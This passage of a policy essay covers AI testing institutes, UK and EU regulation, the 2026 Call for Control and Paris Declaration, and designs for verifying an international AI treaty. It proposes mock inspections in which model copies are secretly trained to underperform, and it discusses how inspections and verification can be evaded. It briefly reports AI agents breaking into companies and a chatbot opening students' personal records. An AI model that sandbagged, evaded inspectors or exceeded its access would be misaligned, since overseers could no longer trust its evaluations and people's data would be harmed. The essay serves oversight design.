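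Ministers were much less willing to accept a general duty to test. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that they would seek common standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing a dedicated AI law. Four days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a legal duty to have independent tests before release would be counterproductive. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he mainly feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. He also argued that no single country could pass it alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

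Reynolds may have been thinking mainly of British businesses and other users. But Constantin also cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. If the report is right, consent-based access has become an argument against mandated access, as skeptics predicted. The mechanism differs a little from the usual account of the postponement effect, in which voluntary testing makes people feel safe. These officials do not seem to feel safe, but they value what the institute can see now and are afraid of losing it.

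A rough calculation shows when that fear would justify waiting. Suppose early access is worth 6 to ministers, and a testing law is worth 8 if developers obey it and nothing if they withdraw from Britain. Ministers should then accept the law only if they think the chance of withdrawal is below 25%. But voluntary access can also fail, as it did in September when the White House asked developers to hold models back. If ministers expect to get only 70% of its value, or 4.2, they should accept the law when they think the chance of withdrawal is below about 47%.

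Nobody knows how likely this is. Byrne believes that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, presumably because developers want British customers. GovAI's research gives this view some support. Smith quotes figures showing that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The gap is only four percentage points, even though the EU has a law on advanced models and Britain does not. The comparison is imperfect because the EU is a much larger market. The figures also cover releases to customers rather than an institute's early access, which is easier for a developer to withdraw.

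Reynolds has a good argument for acting with other countries, since a developer would lose more by leaving several markets than by leaving one. But other governments can reason the same way, and each may wait for the rest to act.

The Network matters little here, because officials would fear losing early access just as much without it.

### The European Union legislated first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first evaluator institute opened. The EU's membership of the Network therefore shows that binding law and voluntary testing can coexist, but not that either led to the other.

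The EU came close to choosing self-regulation for the most capable models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of the stricter duties under discussion, but the final Act included the binding rules that the AI Office now enforces. The dispute was about company pledges, not government testing. Unlike their American and British counterparts, supporters of binding rules in the EU also had the advantage of a nearly finished law and a Parliament that wanted it to cover these models.

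### Two international texts in the autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments published statements on testing advanced AI, neither of which is a treaty. Leaders released the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which companies also signed, was published on 9 November.

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
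|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Leaders of nine countries and nine companies |
| Testing before release | "Mandatory", as part of companies' safety protocols | Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Evaluators' access | Enough to assess the risks | Consistent with existing practices and arrangements |
| Role of governments | Coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents | Oversee compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
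| International institution | UN members should explore one that could "enable verification" | No new institution; signatories will explore a possible mechanism for reporting incidents |
| The Network | Not mentioned | Can help make methods and results comparable |

The first signatories listed in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Call stayed open for others to endorse. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Komaitis has since put the number above 30.

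Five of the Network's ten members were on the first list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Membership did not stop them from asking for mandatory testing. But the United States, Britain, France and Japan had not signed when Stanciuc reported on the Call, and neither had China or India. The governments with the most experience of voluntary testing were therefore mostly absent. A skeptic could blame their absence on that experience, although the United States also has most of the leading developers and had opposed binding rules for other reasons.

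The Call uses the word "mandatory" in a request to companies about their own safety protocols, so the leaders did not clearly ask for a law. They asked UN members only to explore the idea of an institution that would "enable verification". This could mean sending inspectors or writing standards for inspectors who work for someone else.

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of four Network members, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and those of Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, the European Commission, Google and Meta did not sign.

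One reading is that the Paris Declaration weakened the Call. Seven weeks after leaders had asked for mandatory testing, developers promised only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with the further condition "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Most evaluators currently need the developer's consent, so a developer could refuse a test and still claim to be following the Declaration. The Declaration also dropped the proposal for an institution. Skeptics will notice that the weaker text is the one that names the Network, and that companies would probably not have signed anything much stronger.

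The Declaration can also be read as a practical first step by a different group. Only five countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) were on the first lists of signatories to both the Call and the Declaration. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the Call in September, so for them the Declaration may have been an advance. It also brought in companies that a treaty would have to regulate, and they committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could later help inspectors find violations that no test would reveal. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

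The Declaration's strongest passage goes further than anything in the Call, committing signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment depends on national law. In France, the AI Act already gives it some content. In Britain, no regulator has general authority over advanced models, so it adds little until Parliament legislates. Reynolds rejected a legal testing duty less than a month after his government had signed.

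It is fair to say that the Declaration dilutes the Call, because no evaluator could use the Declaration to demand access to a model. There is much less evidence that the Network caused the weaker wording. The Declaration's sentence about the Network concerns comparable methods and wider access to results, and signatories could have added it to the Call without weakening the Call. The five countries that signed both texts can do most to settle which reading is right. If they press at the UN or in Britain's G20 talks for an institution with powers of verification, the Declaration will look like a first step. If they start to cite the Declaration as a reason not to create one, the skeptics' case will be much stronger.

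## Which features of a network would make it a step toward a treaty

The Network's members could change how it works without waiting for the UN or a treaty. Some changes would make the Network more useful to later inspectors, and others would make it harder for governments to treat it as a substitute for binding rules. Most of these changes carry the risk that the American government or the leading developers will decide the Network asks too much and stop cooperating.

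### Putting the institutes into law

A treaty would probably need laws that keep an institute in existence and let it demand models from developers, share confidential results abroad, and bring foreign inspectors into a company's buildings. The bill on the US center that a House committee approved in June would keep the center in existence. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closer to providing the power to demand models.

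These laws matter most in the few countries where companies build advanced models. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, because those tests require deep access and security clearances. Other members would then have to accept results they could not check. *Who Watches*, a study of arms control inspectors by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends starting with oversight between a government and a lab while states prepare for multilateral inspection.

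A statute could make things worse if it copied the US center's mission of making voluntary agreements with developers, because developer consent, now a habit, would become a legal principle. A law that gives testers real power faces the objection, raised by Jonathan Reynolds in Britain, that developers will keep their best models away from the country that passes it. Members could reduce this risk by passing similar laws at about the same time, but each would have to trust the others not to drop out.

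### Review dates and triggers

The European carmakers' promise had a deadline, so everyone could see when it was failing. The Network has no such deadline. Its members could agree to publish, by the end of 2028, say, a joint assessment of whether developers gave them the access they asked for. They would also have to decide what happens if they cannot agree on the assessment. If voluntary testing continues anyway, a reluctant member loses nothing by blocking it. If joint exercises stop until members settle on a better arrangement, everyone has a reason to negotiate, but the Network might lose its most useful work.

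A trigger would depend on an event instead of a date. For example, governments could agree to make testing before release compulsory once any model can carry out a specified attack on a simulated company network without help. According to Komaitis, the Call for Control suggests a related idea, an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister (2026) want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

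Unlike a single institute, a network has members that can confirm each other's results. Suppose ten institutes test a model that is really below the trigger, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring it above. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Requiring at least two institutes to score the model above the trigger lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 9%. But this works only for models that several institutes can test, and at present few institutes have access to closed models before release.

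When access depends on consent and a high score brings compulsory testing, developers also have a reason to withhold the models they expect to score high. Members could address this by treating a refusal as a score above the threshold. Evaluators may feel pressure to keep scores low too, since a high score would force their own ministers to act.

Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the suggested interval for revising such thresholds ranges from a couple of months to a year.

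A trigger in a non-binding text is only a promise, and Britain has already failed to keep its 2024 pledge to legislate within a year. A parliament could instead pass the testing duty now and leave it dormant until the trigger is met. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, recommends something similar for emergencies, namely government powers with trigger conditions defined in advance and subject to democratic accountability. Dormant powers are probably easier to pass than immediate ones because they cost companies nothing at first. For the same reason, ministers could easily use them to look decisive while choosing a trigger that is never met.

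### Mock inspections

In a mock inspection, one team hides a violation and another looks for it. This would give the institutes practice with people who want to deceive them, which they lack. For example, an institute could make 20 copies of an open-weight model, secretly train five of them to underperform on a test of hacking skills, and give all 20 to teams from other members.

The 15 untouched copies matter as much as the five altered ones because they show how often the inspectors make false accusations. Suppose the inspectors catch four of the five altered copies but also wrongly accuse three of the 15. If a treaty covered 100 models and five of them were altered, inspectors with the same error rates would catch four of the five and wrongly accuse 19 of the other 95. No government would accept that, and it is much better to discover such an error rate in an exercise than after a treaty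 is in force.

A second kind of exercise would take place at a data centre, where the host might falsify its records or conceal a group of chips. Nuclear inspectors check a facility's design for hidden rooms or piping, including during construction, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. If someone has tampered with 50 of a data centre's 1,000 racks, a random check of just 45 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

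Nobody seems to have held a mock inspection for AI yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed attempts to get around a verification regime as a topic for future research. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a design for parties that distrust each other, which critics still need to attack on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post in the personal newsletter nacicankaya, describes engineers who are planning small demonstrations of devices that tap a data centre's network traffic and expect to use off-the-shelf parts.

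The Network could hold mock inspections without waiting for this equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections of data centres as possible now. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible. Mock inspections would help show how much of that audit inspectors could do without.

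*Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts trial inspections last in a five-phase path from the Network to an international agency, after common standards and remote monitoring. It notes that the IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. Real inspections need a rule to enforce, so it makes sense for them to come late, but trials can start earlier, as they did at chemical plants while diplomats were still drafting the convention.

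The main drawback of these exercises is that opponents of a treaty will cite any failure by the inspectors, as some American senators cited doubts about verification when they rejected the nuclear test ban. Publishing every trick that worked would also help future cheats, so members might publish success rates and keep the methods confidential. Developers may refuse to host an exercise, but members could use open-weight models and a government-owned computer instead, so the exercises are unlikely to drive any company away.

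### Publishing refusals

Institutes publish many of their tests, but the public learned from newspapers that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before launch. An institute could report such cases itself in a public log. Each entry would name the model and state what the institute asked for, what it received, how many days it had, and whether a developer or a government was responsible for any refusal.

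The log would correct the inflated confidence in voluntary testing that contributes to the postponement effect. Twelve published tests are much more impressive if there were twelve new models than if there were thirty. The log would also provide evidence to use at a review date or to decide whether a trigger has been met.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, makes a related argument from her work as an AI auditor. A university hired her to examine a chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions, and she found it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the problem but kept no official record of it because no rule required one. August concludes that outsiders usually learn of such failures only if the developers let them. She proposes compulsory registration of advanced models before deployment, legal deadlines for reporting incidents,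 and independent audits that cover testing environments as well as released products. Registration would supply the total number of models needed for a log of refusals, since an institute cannot record a refusal for a model it does not know exists.

Developers could object that a log reveals unreleased products. The institute could address this by publishing each entry only after launch. A harder problem is that an institute that wants good relations may stop asking for things it expects a company to refuse, so those refusals would never appear in the log. To prevent this, it would have to send every developer the same request. Some companies might respond by ending cooperation altogether, but legislators would see this and know that they could not rely on consent.

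UK AISI could start a log of refusals without a new law or the other members' agreement. The Paris Declaration already commits its signatories to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and they could publish refusals in the same format.

### Bringing in rivals

Observer status would let Chinese experts attend the Network's technical meetings and comment on drafts. This would answer the objection that China had no part in writing the methods. The experts would also get to know their foreign colleagues before political conditions improved, as Soviet seismologists did. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts an agency of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at controls on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. The same obstacles apply to observers. The United States might well leave rather than admit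 them, since its center's goals include protecting American AI from adversaries.

A parallel exercise would require less, because nobody would have to visit a laboratory, share a secret or join anything. Evaluators in China and in the Network would choose an open-weight model, agree on a procedure and run it separately. Each side would give its sealed results to a third party, which would open both sets on the same day, so that neither side could adjust its work to match the other's results.

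This would also be good practice for the kind of treaty the two countries might sign. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms-control treaties. States inspected each other 95% of the time in treaties between two parties, while treaties among many parties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. A draft treaty against superintelligence from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building such systems, follows the two-party pattern even though it would be open to more countries. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve large training runs. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also has each of the two governments run its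 own verification.

Closed models are the hardest to verify. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Lawfare describes a possible way around this, in which one country runs an agreed program on its private data. The other country sees only the result, but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data. A later parallel exercise could try this method on a closed model that no longer has much commercial value.

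Other proposals would begin in a wider forum. Finlay suggests that a few countries run joint regulatory trials, as financial regulators already do. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability. A UN process would make it easier for China to take part, but a large assembly is poorly suited to finding and fixing flaws in a test.

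### Settling methods and leaving access open

Members could agree on how to test while stating that they have not agreed on who may demand a test. Otherwise, an official may later treat their practice as a rule. The Paris Declaration already makes this more likely by tying independent evaluation to existing practices and arrangements.

Members could make this change by adding only a few sentences to the Network's guidance. These would say that the guidance applies equally to voluntary and compulsory testing, and that following it does not limit any government's right to require access. They would also list the minimum access each method needs. For instance, asking a model a set of questions requires only an ordinary interface, while retraining it to look for hidden skills requires access to its weights. A treaty could then change the access terms without anyone rewriting the tests. Framework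 conventions are similar. States first sign a broad treaty and negotiate the details later in protocols, ideally with the subjects and timetable fixed at the start, according to research that Scholefield and colleagues cite.

The danger is that the question of access is never resolved. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that early in 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and settled for a partial ban.

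But better methods can make such a dispute easier to settle. Suppose instruments leave 50 tremors a year unexplained, one of them caused by a bomb. Seven visits to randomly chosen sites have a 14% chance of finding it, and three visits have a 6% chance. If better instruments leave only ten tremors unexplained, three visits have a 30% chance. So governments that agree on methods first may find they need less access than they feared. The American government could still object to any mention of compulsory access, but these sentences would not require it to do anything, so they would give it only a weak reason to leave.

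### Where the Network should lead

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with the institutes at the core of its inspectorate. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. Developers of models above it would have to let public evaluators look inside the models during training, at intervals the institutes approve, and convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. If a developer failed, its government would have to make it pause. Accredited private auditors could check each company's security and management.

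This plan makes the fullest use of existing staff, but it changes their job by giving people who now negotiate for a developer's help the power to stop its most valuable project. A government could also press its own institute to clear a national champion, which is easy to imagine given the recent history of the US center. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

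Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new organisation from the start. It would mainly monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, with site visits as a backup. They expect hiring to be difficult because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. In this design the institutes would mainly supply test methods and perhaps some recruits.

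Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also want an international agency, but a milder one that would maintain evidence, support common standards and help governments build expertise, without licensing every model. As a global body, it would also host the Network's work. They would let willing states begin without the United States and China, which is politically realistic but leaves out most of the leading developers.

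Several legal scholars argued in 2026 for a more ambitious approach. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that constraints on the development and deployment of advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. If both claims are right, each country mainly lacks assurance that the other will comply, and the Network's technical work is very valuable. If the two governments want different rules, or each still hopes to win the race, better testing will not lead to an agreement.

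Komaitis doubts that any single institution should be in charge. He points out that separate bodies handle the internet's technical standards, addresses and domain names, and none runs the whole internet. For AI, he wants many capable institutes, connected by common standards, accreditation and ways to get controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

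Komaitis's plan covers testing better than enforcement. If London finds that a model breaks a rule and Nairobi finds that it doesn't, either somebody has to settle the disagreement or each government must judge for itself. Under the nuclear test ban, governments share data and make their own judgments, so a distributed network is compatible with a treaty. Komaitis's accreditation scheme would also be useful under any of the other plans, because a treaty would need to define which institutes' results count.

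All of these plans must give countries a reason to stay. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes selling the most advanced chips only to countries that meet an international agency's standards. Countries could not easily stockpile these chips, since new generations replace them quickly. Both incentives could keep smaller members from leaving but would do little to keep the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers and leads the effort to control chip exports.

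### What to have ready before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better design can produce a binding agreement in normal times. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees little to gain from international limits. China will not open its models to outsiders. They think a crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and weakening the countries that block agreement. The Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter global rules for banks.

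Most of their examples are crises that led to new rules, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do include COVID-19 as a warning, and acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance. The events of summer 2026 are another reason for caution. AI agents broke into real companies, and by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to August. American legislators wrote stronger bills, but none had become law by early December. A crisis may have to do great harm before governments adopt new rules.

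Chesterman and Hall reply that guardrails before a disaster are almost always cheaper than repairs afterwards, and that governments that wait for one will already have failed. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare now, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But a minister could easily read their argument as permission to do nothing until a disaster happens.

Preparation matters because political interest fades. Suppose that after a crisis there is a 50% chance every six months that governments lose interest. If negotiators need three years to develop tests, draft rules and train inspectors, the chance that governments are still willing at the end is under 2%. If most of that work is already done and they need only nine months, the chance is about 35%.

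A draft agreement would save the most time. Chatham House cites an amendment to phase down certain cooling gases, which the United States and others had ready years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. Chatham House recommends that such drafts have a fixed core and separate parts that governments can select to fit the emergency. This suits AI because nobody knows whether the crisis will involve hacking, biology or loss of control. The Network could write the technical parts, including the tests, the access each one needs and the procedure for a disputed result, without taking a position on whether there should be a treaty.

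Chatham House also wants institutes to have formal roles in a crisis and sees the Network as the best home for expert teams that could respond quickly across borders. These teams would need legal authority to obtain a developer's records within hours. Without it, they would have to ask for help from the company that may have caused the disaster. Governments might also announce the teams as their answer to the crisis and set the draft treaty aside, so one plan should include both.

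After a crisis, governments would probably argue first about who or what caused it. Chatham House notes that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 deepened political divisions and damaged later cooperation. If a model attacked another country's power grid, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an investigation by ten American allies, nor would American officials have much reason to believe a Chinese one. Experts from both sides would need to agree beforehand which logs to preserve, how to seal them and who could examine them.
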